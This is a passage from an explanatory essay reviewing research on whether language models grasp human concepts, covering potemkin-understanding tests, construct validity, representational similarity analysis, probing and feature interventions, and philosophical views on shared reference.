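Mancoridis and colleagues then looked for potemkins in seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku must know what a haiku is.

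The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly by judging whether examples were valid, generating examples under certain constraints, and editing examples so that they did or did not fit the concept.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 27% |
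| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is double the share of wrong classifications, because a model that guessed would get half of them wrong and Mancoridis and colleagues wanted guessing to score 1. The reported rates, if compared directly, make classifying look like the hardest task, though it had the fewest errors.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then failed to produce a rhyme when writing in that scheme, but when asked, it correctly answered that its words did not rhyme. A person seems unlikely to give all three answers.

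The weakest part of Mancoridis and colleagues' argument is the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. A student can memorise the definition of a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium without being able to find one. If many people are like this student, a correct definition doesn't show that a person understands the concept, and a model that can define it but not use it has failed in the same way many people do. The paper gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but we can't estimate how often people would fail from selected examples. To measure that, the study needed to give people the same tasks.

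Mancoridis and colleagues addressed part of this objection with a stricter keystone. In a supplementary analysis, a model passed only if it defined the concept and also classified several examples correctly. The models that passed did only modestly better on ten further examples. So the gap isn't just a result of using one definition as the whole test, although the analysis still doesn't show how people would compare.

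The models may also have given some wrong answers for reasons other than misunderstanding. For the psychological biases, they had to classify posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists also classified the posts, and the correct answer was the one at least two of them gave, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with the third. Claude 3.5 made no errors when it generated and edited examples of biases, but it got 31% of the classifications wrong. Perhaps it had a gap in its concept of catastrophising that showed up only in other people's posts, but it may just have disagreed with the psychologists about some difficult cases.

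### Do the models contradict themselves?

A model could fail these tests because it has a consistent but wrong interpretation of the concept, or because it has no consistent interpretation. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was an example.

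The paper again doubles the rates to get its scores. Before doubling, the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases on average. GPT-4o did so in 32% and Claude 3.5 in about 30%, while OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, did so in only about 2%. The paper's conclusion that models have a deeper incoherence in how they represent concepts fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 much better than the other seven models.

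Consistency does not guarantee a correct interpretation, either. Qwen2-VL contradicted itself in only 6% or 7% of cases, but it was the least accurate of the seven models in the main test at classifying examples, getting about a third wrong. It might have misunderstood the concepts in a consistent way. Or it might have produced simple examples that it could easily recognise later, which would have made the consistency test easier than the main one. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) applies a related check to models released since late 2024 by comparing the proofs a model writes with its separate judgements about what follows from what.

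Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write new questions about a concept, answer them, and grade the answers. The models' grades were wrong about 31% of the time. The paper calls this a lower bound on the rate of potemkins because some misunderstandings would go unnoticed. The true rate could be lower, though, because some wrong grades might not come from misunderstanding the concept. The instructions told the model to accept an answer only if all of its reasoning was completely correct, so a model that understood the concept might reject a good answer over a detail.

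### Newer models

The failure rates from 2025 may not apply to later models, which are better at many things. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on a related ability, judging whether a definition is correct. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software engineering and made a false version of each. In some they deleted a phrase, so that a hyperparameter was no longer a variable that defines the structure "of a neural network". In others they replaced words with related ones.

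They expected the models to recognise nearly all the correct definitions, which had probably been in the training text, and to miss many of the false ones. Instead, most of the models caught false definitions well but also rejected many correct ones. Opus 4.6 was the exception: it often noticed a problem with a definition and accepted it anyway.

A model that rejected everything would catch every false definition, just as a pigeon that responded "same" to everything would get every matching pair right. A high score on false definitions is therefore impressive only if the model also accepts the true ones. Some false definitions may also have been easy to catch because they were badly worded. One describes an ontology as the "logical structure of the relation used to describe a domain of aspects", which a reader could reject without knowing what an ontology is.

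This test shows that models from 2026 can have trouble with definitions in ways that their general ability wouldn't lead us to expect. Unlike the potemkin test, it didn't require models to give definitions or apply them to examples, so it can't establish whether the gap between defining a concept and using it has narrowed.

### Why passing a test is not proof

A model may pass a test that people with a concept pass without having the concept itself. The case for crediting a model with a concept often rests on the invalid inference that passing is enough. Similarly, knowing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris doesn't mean you have climbed it, even though everyone who has climbed it knows where it is.

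We could repair the argument by changing the first premise to "people pass only if they have the concept". That justifies the conclusion for people, but not for a model. For a model, we need the premise that anything that passes has the concept, and experience with human test-takers can't establish that.

The argument can still make the conclusion probable. How much it does so depends on how likely a system would be to pass without the concept. According to Bayes' theorem,

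odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | concept) / P(pass | no concept).

Passing a test can be strong evidence that a student has a concept but weak evidence that a model does, because the model may be more likely to pass without it. As an invented example, suppose that a student and a model each have a 50% chance of having the concept before the test, and that either would pass 95% of the time with it. If students without the concept pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the student has it to 95%. If a model without the concept would pass 60% of the time, perhaps because its training data included thousands of similar tests, a pass raises the probability that the model has it only to 61%.

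Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it is meant to. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, argue that a test's validity depends on assumptions about who is taking it. Tests of whether children understand false beliefs, for example, rely on what we know about how children develop. A model might pass such a test by reproducing patterns from its training text, without reasoning about anybody's beliefs.

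### How to make a pass more convincing

New items reduce the chance that a model has remembered the answers. Millière and Buckner report that GPT-3 matched nine-year-old children on standard false-belief stories but did much worse when another researcher made small changes to them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers reword well-known human test questions and write several versions of each. The pigeons that treated yellow like red show why rewording may not be enough. A model that has learned the pattern of a famous puzzle can still use it to answer a version with different names and places.

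Varied tasks help because a shortcut that works for one is less likely to work for all. A model might define slant rhyme from memory, but remembering the definition wouldn't be enough to recognise one in a new poem or write one about gravity. But if the tasks share a weakness, adding more of them helps little. Showing a pigeon another hundred arrays of 16 icons wouldn't have revealed whether it was judging variety.

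Researchers can also check whether a model makes the same mistakes as people. This bears directly on the assumption behind keystone sets, since a test designed for human misunderstandings works better if the model's misunderstandings are human ones. The usual statistic is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where a person and a model agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

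Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, applied a version of this measure to 45 vision models that had to recognise objects from their silhouettes. Of these, 34 were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of the 34 overlapped with people in which images they got wrong as much as people overlapped with one another. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four. If the models had been judged on accuracy alone, the other 30 would have looked just as human, or more so.

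Matching errors are not conclusive, because some items are difficult for almost any system. If half of a silhouette is missing, people and models may both fail without having anything else in common. The statistic also records only whether an answer was wrong, so a person who mistakes a bear for a dog counts as agreeing with a model that mistakes it for a chair. With 80 images, a model that is right 95% of the time makes only four errors, which are very few to compare. Language models may also have learned people's typical mistakes from text, along with the right answers.

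The strongest control is to state in advance what each rival explanation predicts and then test a case where the predictions differ. Young and Wasserman did this with mixed arrays in their work on variety. Musker and Pavlick did something similar for words such as "mop" in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023), using a theory of how people think about household objects.

In one of the stories, Jane ties thick cloth to a long stick to wipe up a spill, and John later uses it for the same purpose. Other versions changed one detail, such as replacing the cloth with plastic bags. According to the theory, what the object is made of matters more than why Jane made it, and what John does with it matters more than what he intends. Someone who relied on loose associations between words might be influenced equally by all four factors.

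GPT-3 seemed to use the words competently. Its yes-or-no answers correlated with people's ratings at 0.81, but they agreed with the theory in only four of six key comparisons. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.88 and followed the human pattern much more closely. They also shared people's main departure from the theory, which was that physical structure mattered most in deciding whether to call the object a mop.

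An overall correlation would have made the two models look similar, but testing the theory's specific predictions showed a difference between them. Musker and Pavlick were nevertheless reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 processed the words as people do. They also used stories from a 2004 study, so GPT-4 might have been trained on them. New stories would have made the result more convincing.

The same approach would work for coordination tests. If a model chooses Saturday night when its partner is from Nottingham, it may be predicting the partner's choice or just naming a popular time to go out. A test could help distinguish these explanations by telling the model that its partner works every Saturday night. If the model still chose Saturday, the second explanation would fit better.

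### When failure is misleading

A failed test is not conclusive either. Linguists distinguish competence, which is what somebody knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Millière and Buckner point out that a model's good performance may not reflect competence, and that some of its errors may not reflect a lack of it.

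In one experiment described in *Comparative Cognition*, pigeons that had to peck the first picture twenty times before choosing a match learned the matching concept fully, while those that had to peck it only once memorised the displays. If researchers had tried only one peck, they might have concluded that pigeons can't learn the concept. Testing with new items is a good control against memorisation, but pigeons that have learned the concept may still fail the test. Pigeons tend to be afraid of new things, and *Macphail (1987) Revisited* notes that this can reduce their accuracy when new items first appear.

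Musker and Pavlick found a similar problem with GPT-3. Its answers correlated with people's ratings at 0.67 when it used the same 1-to-7 scale they had, and at 0.81 when it answered yes or no. Part of its poor score came from difficulty using the scale rather than from its concept of a mop.

The game theory tasks in the potemkin study could have had this problem too. A model might have to write down a game in which one player's equilibrium strategy is to take the first action with a specified probability. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory generation task they attempted, but a person who understood equilibrium might also fail without pencil and paper.

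Anyone determined to credit a model with a concept can always explain away its failures by blaming the wording, the format or the arithmetic. Millière and Buckner note that such explanations need independent evidence, even for people, and that researchers often don't provide it. One way to get that evidence is to remove the suspected obstacle and change nothing else, for example by giving the model a calculator for the game theory tasks. If it then produced correct games, arithmetic was probably the problem, but if it still failed, a misunderstanding of equilibrium would be a better explanation.

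## Do a model's internal representations resemble ours, and can that be measured?

The tests described so far rely on a model's answers. Systems that work differently can give the same answers, so researchers have also compared models' internal representations with what psychologists know about people's concepts. This could also help with the problem of keystone sets, because a model that organises its concepts as people do seems more likely to misunderstand them in human ways.

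If a model picks the Eiffel Tower as the place to meet a stranger in Paris, and a café near the Bastille as the place to meet an old friend, those choices are evidence about its behaviour. As the model processes each prompt, the units of its network take on numerical values called activations. A researcher might train a probe, a simple program that predicts some property from the activations. If the probe can predict whether the partner is a stranger or a friend, that is evidence that the activations encode the difference. The researcher might then alter the activations so that they encode a friend while the prompt still describes a stranger. If the model switches to the café, that is evidence that the encoded information causally affects its choice.

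An internal representation has to carry information and also help to produce the model's behaviour. A probe can establish only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. A kitchen thermometer, for example, carries information about the temperature even if the cook never looks at it. Many papers use "representation" more loosely, for anything a probe can read or even for a table of ratings.

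The evidence about people's concepts is mostly behavioural. Psychologists ask people which things are similar, how strongly a word makes them think of a smell, or what a plant is, and infer from the answers how their concepts are organised. Brain scans record internal activity, but far more coarsely than researchers can record a model's activations. Researchers therefore mostly compare a model's activations, or just its answers, with people's answers.

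### Comparing distances

No unit in a model corresponds to a particular part of a person, so comparing the two number by number would make no sense. Representational similarity analysis instead compares the distances between items in one system with the distances between the same items in the other. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, illustrate this with pasta, noodles and roses. Pasta and roses might both get high ratings for smell, but people consider pasta more like noodles because of how the two look and taste.

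Here are some invented numbers for a person's ratings and for two units in a model:

| | Person: smell | Person: taste | Model: unit 1 | Model: unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pasta** | 5 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| **Noodles** | 2 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| **Roses** | 5 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

The researcher treats each row as a point and works out the straight-line distance between every two points. For the person, the distance between pasta and noodles is √((5 − 2)² + (4 − 4)²) = 3. The full lists are:

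| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| **Pasta and noodles** | 3 | 6 |
| **Pasta and roses** | 4 | 8 |
| **Noodles and roses** | 5 | 10 |

The last step is to correlate the two lists, often by rank. In both systems, pasta and noodles are the closest pair and noodles and roses are the furthest apart, so the correlation is 1. The model's distances are twice as large, and neither of its units stands for smell or taste, but these differences don't affect the correlation. It measures representational similarity, the degree to which two systems place the same items at similar relative distances.

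Three distances can be ranked in only six orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six. With 30 items there are 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 distances, so chance is no longer a concern, but the choice of items still is. If half were tools and half were reptiles, any system that separated tools from reptiles would score well, even if it did not capture which reptiles resemble each other.

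The method works on any table of numbers, including activations, ratings and brain scans, so the meaning of a high score depends on where the numbers came from. Xu, Peng and colleagues applied it to ratings that models gave, so their results are about the models' behaviour.

### Concepts from descriptions

The strongest recent evidence for resemblance comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave models a dictionary task in reverse. The prompt listed some descriptions with the matching words, followed by a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for the model to name. They recorded the model's activations as it was about to produce the word, and treated these as its representation of the concept. Descriptions work better than single words for this because words can be ambiguous. "Bat",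 for example, can mean the animal or the one used in cricket.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues mainly tested Llama 3 70B, which had learned only from text. It correctly named 80% of the objects from their descriptions after one example and 89% after 24. The researchers also tried to mislead it by including the description it would have to name in the prompt, paired with a wrong label such as a random string. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word, so it was doing more than looking up the description in the prompt.

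The distances between concepts also stabilised. The structure the model formed after 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with the one it formed after 120.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues then used these internal states to predict several kinds of human judgement. People had rated how similar pairs of words are in meaning, and the model's similarities correlated with those ratings at 0.78. The correlation was 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. The states also predicted how people rate things on particular scales, such as animals by speed. The correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 such scales and was weakest for clothing by age.

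In another test, people saw three photographs and chose the odd one out. The model's distances predicted 52.4% of these choices. Guessing would get 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits any prediction to about 67.7%. The model was about 56% of the way from guessing to that limit, (52.4 − 33.3) / (67.7 − 33.3), compared with about 30% for the older word lists. It did worst when people chose by colour or texture.

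Finally, Xu, Zhang and colleagues fitted weights to the model's internal states to predict activity at each point in the brains of three people looking at photographs of the objects. The predictions worked across much of the visual system, particularly in areas that respond to categories such as faces and places. In areas that handle early vision, numbers derived from people's similarity judgements explained more of the activity than the model's internal states did, which fits the model's weakness on colour and texture.

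It is impressive that a system with no eyes can predict so much about how people respond to pictures. These results show what the activations encode, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out that models produce text one token at a time and don't necessarily draw on these representations when they do so. They also found that models whose structure was more like Llama's did better on a range of other tasks, which might suggest that the structure is useful. But larger models trained on more text tended to have both the structure and the better performance, so the correlation doesn't show that one produces the other.

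### Flowers without petals

The weakness on colour and texture is part of a broader pattern. Xu, Peng and colleagues compared how people and four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini) rated about 4,442 words. Some scales covered qualities that aren't tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how arousing a word is, or how good or bad. Others covered how much one experiences a thing through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five parts of the body. For example, people can smell a flower and pick it by hand.

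The models' ratings resembled people's most on the scales with no direct link to the body, less on the sensory scales and least on those about movement. For each scale and model, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people detectably less than people agreed with one another. The table counts the cases in which it did not:

| | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| **Not tied to senses or movement** | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
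| **Sensory** | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| **Movement** | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

Only GPT-4 succeeded on any of the sensory and movement scales. It had learned from images as well as text, and its advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on scales closely related to vision, as we would expect if images had supplied some of what text leaves out. But GPT-4 probably differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and the companies reveal little about how they train their models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the images. Gemini, which also learned from images, matched people on none of the sensory scales by this standard.

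The distances gave slightly different results. For the two GPT models, the match with people was only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on those with no direct link to the body, but about 0.2 lower on the movement scales. A model can order things much as people do when the senses are combined and still differ from them on each sense separately.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) found a much larger difference between models and people on abstract concepts, at least when models answered freely. This is the opposite of what we should expect if the meaning of abstract concepts comes mostly from language, since that should make them easier for a system without a body. The researchers repeated with models two experiments in which people had listed whatever properties, situations or associations a word brought to mind. For "art", someone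 might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted each answer into a category, such as senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, or mere verbal association. They then calculated the share of each word's answers in each category and correlated the models' shares with people's.

They also repeated an experiment in which people had rated words directly on 14 scales, such as how strongly they related each word to emotion or sound.

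| Task | Best of 21 models | People with people |
|---|---|---|
| **List properties of 293 abstract nouns** | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| **List properties of 236 abstract words** | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| **Rate 751 nouns on 14 scales** | 0.76 | 0.89 |

When listing properties, the models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states. Their answers were also much more like one another's than like people's. Larger models did better at the ratings but not at listing properties. The first experiment gave people German words and the models English translations, but the second used different words and categories and found a similar gap. Another model sorted the answers, and re-sorting some of them by hand changed the correlation by only about 0.01.

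A model can evidently have the information people use but not use it unless asked. Chlapanis and colleagues included models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the problem isn't limited to older systems. It matters for coordination because if a model's first association with "art" is a related word and a person's is a concert, the two may fail to match even though the model would rate "art" on every scale much as the person does.

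### Does the structure depend on the question?

Earlier research had found that a model's apparent concepts could change with the task. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) used three tasks to estimate the conceptual distances among 30 items, made up of 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools. People listed the items' features, chose which of two items was more like a third, or rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. The features came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other answers from English speakers in the United States.

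Despite these differences, the human structures matched closely, with distances from one task accounting for 72% to 96% of the variation in distances from another. GPT-3's structures were much less consistent with one another. Its feature lists gave a structure close to people's, accounting for 89% of the variation in the structure from human feature lists. But its pair ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in its other two structures. Suresh and colleagues suggested that the model may have no stable core of concepts behind its answers.

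The human result is less striking than it sounds because the items were tools and reptiles, and the division between living and non-living things shaped all three structures. GPT-3 was inconsistent mostly in the task with a 1-to-7 scale. It also had trouble with such a scale in Musker and Pavlick's experiments, so some of the inconsistency may have come from how it handles numbers.

Llama's structure in the reverse-dictionary task was very stable, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues varied only the examples in the prompt and always asked it to name something from its description. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the gap between 0.37 for listing properties and 0.76 for rating them suggests that the question still matters a great deal for models from 2026.

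### How alike are people?

We can't reasonably expect a model to resemble people more than people resemble each other. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) asked 125 people to define nine everyday concepts, including a plant, a rose, a jacket and chess, in 100 to 150 characters. They used a language model to turn each definition into a vector (a list of numbers), and measured how similar the vectors were on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

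Two people's definitions of a rose scored 0.69 on average, and a definition of a rose compared with one of a jacket scored 0.33. Two definitions of a plant scored 0.57, slightly less than the 0.60 for a definition of a rose compared with one of a flower. By this measure, people talking about the same broad concept can differ more than people talking about different but related ones. Much of the variation came from particular people whose definitions were unusually far from everybody else's, or unusually close.

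The same people chose which of two descriptions better fitted their idea of each concept, for example a tall oak in a wild forest or a small orchid in a pot. The similarity between a participant's own definition and the two descriptions predicted their choice 63.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% using another participant's definition, so knowing whose definition it was helped very little. People's ideas of a plant may be much alike, or 150 characters may be too few to express how they differ. Four in five participants were not native English speakers, so the numbers may partly reflect differences in how they write.

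Durstewitz and Buehler also review older evidence that people disagree about what falls under a concept and agree more with their own earlier answers than with other people's. Marti and colleagues (2023) found that people strongly tended to assume that others understood a concept as they did. Philosophers dispute whether sharing a concept requires closely similar internal representations. If it does, people might share fewer concepts than they think.

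These differences between people make it harder to set a fair benchmark. The 0.97 in the study of abstract nouns estimates how well two groups of people would match after averaging. Averaging removes personal quirks, so one person's list would match the group less well. Xu, Peng and colleagues compared individuals instead, which is a much more lenient standard.

To see how lenient this test is, suppose each person's ratings combine a consensus with quirks unrelated to anyone else's, and two people's ratings correlate at 0.49. A model that gave exactly the consensus would correlate with each person at √0.49 = 0.70, which is higher than the correlation between two people. Something like this happened on the scale for how good or bad a word's meaning is, where all four models agreed with individual people better than people agreed with each other. A model whose ratings correlated at only 0.70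 with the consensus would still correlate at 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 with each person, so it would pass the test while missing a good deal of what people have in common.

We should compare a model with the human average to find out whether it has learned what people share, and with individuals to find out whether it is within the normal range of human variation. A model that always gave the average answer would itself be unusual. It might do very well in a coordination test, since the consensus is the best guess about what a stranger will choose, but that would not show that it resembles any particular person.

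We don't know how well a single person's properties for abstract nouns match the group's. Chlapanis and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs, which removes some of the randomness but leaves the model's consistent tendencies. Every model produced fewer properties about emotions and inner states than people did, so randomness can't be the main cause of the gap.

### Does the best fit identify the right model?

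The model whose activations best predict people's judgements may not be the one whose representations are most like people's. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether better prediction implies closer resemblance, in a setting where they knew the right answer.

One study compared 20 image-processing models with about 4.5 million human choices of the odd one out among three photographs. Researchers usually fit each model to such data using a grid of weights that stretches and mixes its activations. A layer with 1,000 units needs a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, or a million adjustable weights. After this fitting, several of the models predicted people's choices almost as well as possible, and none was significantly better than the rest.

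Avitan and Golan then replaced the people with a model. They picked one of the 20, fitted it to the human choices, and had it produce new choices with as much randomness as people show. They then reset all 20 models, including that one, and compared how well each could predict these choices on new images, so that memorising would not help. If the method is sound, the model that produced the choices should predict them best.

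With a few thousand choices to learn from, it won less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for picking a winner at random. It won less than half the time with 100,000 choices and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. When the researchers added ten more models, the figure levelled off at about 70%.

The mistakes were not random, since one model was often picked as the best match for choices that others had produced. The fitting seems to be responsible for many of the errors, because it adjusts every model to match people, which can hide the differences between models. Models that needed large adjustments to match people were harder to identify afterwards. With less fitting, the researchers could identify the right model more often, but all the models predicted people less well.

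This matters for the brain results from the reverse-dictionary task, because Xu, Zhang and colleagues had to fit weights to predict brain activity from the model's states. Good predictions show that the states contain information related to the activity, but not that the brain organises that information in the same way. The problem affects the similarity results less, because they came from distances in the model's own states. Avitan and Golan caution that their figures apply to one task and one set of models, and that the figures don't show how bad the problem is for brain data.

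The simulation was too easy in one respect, because the right answer was always among the candidates. In a real study no candidate is a human mind, so the winner is only the best of the models tested. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing images on which the models disagree, since another million choices on which they all agree would help very little.

### What identical outputs would guarantee

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that under strict conditions, two models with the same outputs must have closely related internal states. Behaviour can therefore sometimes be evidence about a model's internal states, even if very different models can fit the same behaviour.

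The theorem concerns the last step of a language model, in which it turns its final internal state into a score for every possible next token. Let *h*(*x*) be the first model's final state for an input *x*, written as a list of *d* numbers, and let Λ be the grid of weights that turns this state into scores. The second model has a state *h*\*(*x*), also with *d* numbers, and weights Λ\*. The main condition is that all the scores are equal for every input in the set we are comparing:

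Λ\**h*\*(*x*) = Λ*h*(*x*).

The first model's states must also span all *d* dimensions. Both grids must have rank *d*, so changing the state in any direction changes some score.

Since Λ\* loses no information, some grid *L* undoes it. Multiplying both sides of the equation by *L* gives *h*\*(*x*) = *L*Λ*h*(*x*), so a single grid *B* = *L*Λ turns the first model's state into the second's for every input. The same argument in the other direction gives a grid *C* that turns the second model's state back into the first's. Applying *B* and then *C* returns the original state, so *CBh*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) for every input. Because the states span the whole space, *C* must exactly reverse *B*. If the last step also adds a constant to each score, the two states may differ by a fixed shift as well, and a map that allows such a shift is called affine.

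An affine probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state and adds a constant. The result means that if such a probe can read "the partner is a friend" from one model, a matching probe will give the same reading from the other. Lee and Kondor show more generally that when two sets of probes detect the same properties, and neither set contains redundant probes, the models share a single space of properties that those probes can detect. They construct this space by discarding every direction in the internal state that has no effect on any probe's reading. They also used the idea to transfer safety-monitoring probes from one company's model to another's without labelled examples for the second model.

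Models that are equivalent in this sense can still look different under representational similarity analysis. In the example with invented numbers for pasta, noodles and roses, one model might store exactly the person's values for smell and taste. A second might store twice the value for smell and halve it when working out its scores, so the two models' outputs would be identical.

| | First model | Second model |
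|---|---|---|
| **Pasta and noodles** | 3 | 6 |
| **Pasta and roses** | 4 | 4 |
| **Noodles and roses** | 5 | 7.2 |

In the second model, pasta is closer to roses than to noodles, and the rank correlation between the two lists falls from 1 to 0.5. The two models contain the same information and behave the same way, and differ only in the distances between items. So even a perfect match in behaviour wouldn't guarantee that two systems represent the same things as similar, and a poor score for representational similarity doesn't show that a model lacks the information.

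Coordination tests fall far short of the theorem's main condition because they record which option a model chose, not its score for every token. A model that scores the Eiffel Tower, Notre-Dame and the Gare du Nord at 5, 1 and 0 makes the same choice as one that scores them at 2, 1.9 and 0. A researcher with access to the models could record all the scores for a finite list of questions. If the models' scores were equal and the states spanned the space, the theorem would apply to that list. It would not apply to questions outside the list, where the scores might differ and the states might not correspond.

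Lee and Kondor also prove versions for models that agree only approximately. The error depends on how strongly each direction in the state affects the scores, so two models can give nearly the same scores while differing greatly in a direction that barely affects them. The theorem covers only the final state, and any reasoning about a partner might take place in earlier layers. Nobody has found a list of scores in a person's head, or a simple grid of weights that produces it, so the theorem can relate two models but not a model and a person.

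### Changing the representation

Changing a model's activations can show whether the model uses what they encode, which distances and probes can't show. Chlapanis and colleagues did this with abstract concepts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that redescribes activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. First they looked for features in two of Google's Gemma 3 models that became active when the model was about to produce nouns of a certain kind, such as social ones. Then they checked how well each feature's activity followed people's ratings of other words. For most rating scales, the best feature's correlation with people's ratings was between 0.6 and 0.8. Some features matched people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did, particularly for the senses. Picking the best of many features inflates these correlations, but the model still seems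 to encode more than its ratings show.

For the intervention, they took the smaller model's best feature for each of five kinds of content, held it at a high value, and had the model list properties of abstract nouns again.

| Feature held high | Category that grew | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| **Social** | Social | 14.7% |
| **Inner states** | Emotions and inner states | 9.4% |
| **Senses** | Senses and movement | 5.3% |
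| **Movement** | Senses and movement | 4.7% |
| **Space, time and quantity** | Verbal association | 1.7% |

Every change was in the predicted direction, so these features can influence what the model writes. Chlapanis and colleagues treat this only as a check that they had labelled the features correctly. The features were not specific to one category, and some also responded to words outside it. Holding a feature at a high value also overrides what the model would normally do, so it doesn't show whether the model normally uses that feature. A researcher could test this by also removing the feature's usual activity and seeing whether the model then listed fewer social properties.

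A similar experiment could test a coordinated choice. In the question about years, a model might choose 1979 when its partner is a copy of itself and 2000 when its partner is from Nottingham. The researcher would record the model's activations in both cases, find the part that encodes the partner, and copy that part from the Nottingham run into the other run. If the model uses that part to choose a year, its answer should change to 2000 even though the prompt still says that the partner is a copy. Copying in the opposite direction should change 2000 to 1979.

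The researcher would need to check that a random change of the same size does not have the same effect, and that the model can still answer unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. The copied part might encode only "2000", or a preference for round numbers, rather than anything about the partner. To rule this out, the researcher could make the same swap while the model answered the question about prizes, where models often chose chocolate and people chose money. If the swap changed the model's answer from 1979 to 2000 in one question and from chocolate to money in the other, the result would be hard to explain unless the model uses a representation of its partner.

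Even this would not show whether the model's representation resembles a person's. Researchers cannot copy a belief about Nottingham from one person's brain into another's. They can change only what people are told about the partner, so the evidence about people is still behavioural. A model and a person might both rely on a state that encodes the partner's community, while one arranges communities by what they have in common and the other by how often texts mention them together.

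The pattern of changes could narrow this down. The researcher could replace Nottingham with Leeds, Lyon and Lagos in turn and measure how much each swap changes the model's choices. People in Nottingham could answer the same questions with partners from the same cities. If the same swaps had the largest effects on both the model's choices and people's, the model would resemble people in how it uses knowledge about communities, as well as in having it. The resemblance might still hold only for these cities and questions, and the model might have learned the pattern from people's descriptions of one another.

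## What makes it true that two speakers share a concept?

Philosophers disagree about what it is to share a concept. They could therefore disagree about whether a model shares a human concept even if the model's internal states resembled a person's in every way that researchers could measure.

Depending on which theory of concepts is right, a match in a coordination test could be evidence that two speakers share a concept, it could be what sharing the concept consists in, or it could be irrelevant. For comparison, a shared surname is evidence that two people are siblings, having the same parents is what makes them siblings, and liking the same films is irrelevant.

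### Borrowing a concept from other people

Social externalism is the view that a speaker's language community partly fixes what the speaker's concepts refer to. Tyler Burge argued for it with the example of a man who believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, until a doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints. In Burge's view, the man was wrong about arthritis but was still thinking about it.

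Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and experiences, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for a complaint of the thigh. There his belief is true, so it must be a different belief. Nothing inside him is different, so the difference comes from the community.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, retell a case from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they have said something false, so their word "beech" must refer to beeches. According to Putnam, it does so because they defer to experts who can tell the trees apart.

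In the other case, a planet called Twin Earth is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anybody on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". But "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

If people on the two planets talked by radio, they would agree that "water" is clear, falls as rain and is good to drink, and a coordination test would never reveal that they were referring to different liquids. Putnam's speaker would do badly in a reference game with photographs of trees, despite referring to the same trees as a forester. So if social externalism is right, success on a coordination test is neither sufficient nor necessary for sharing content.

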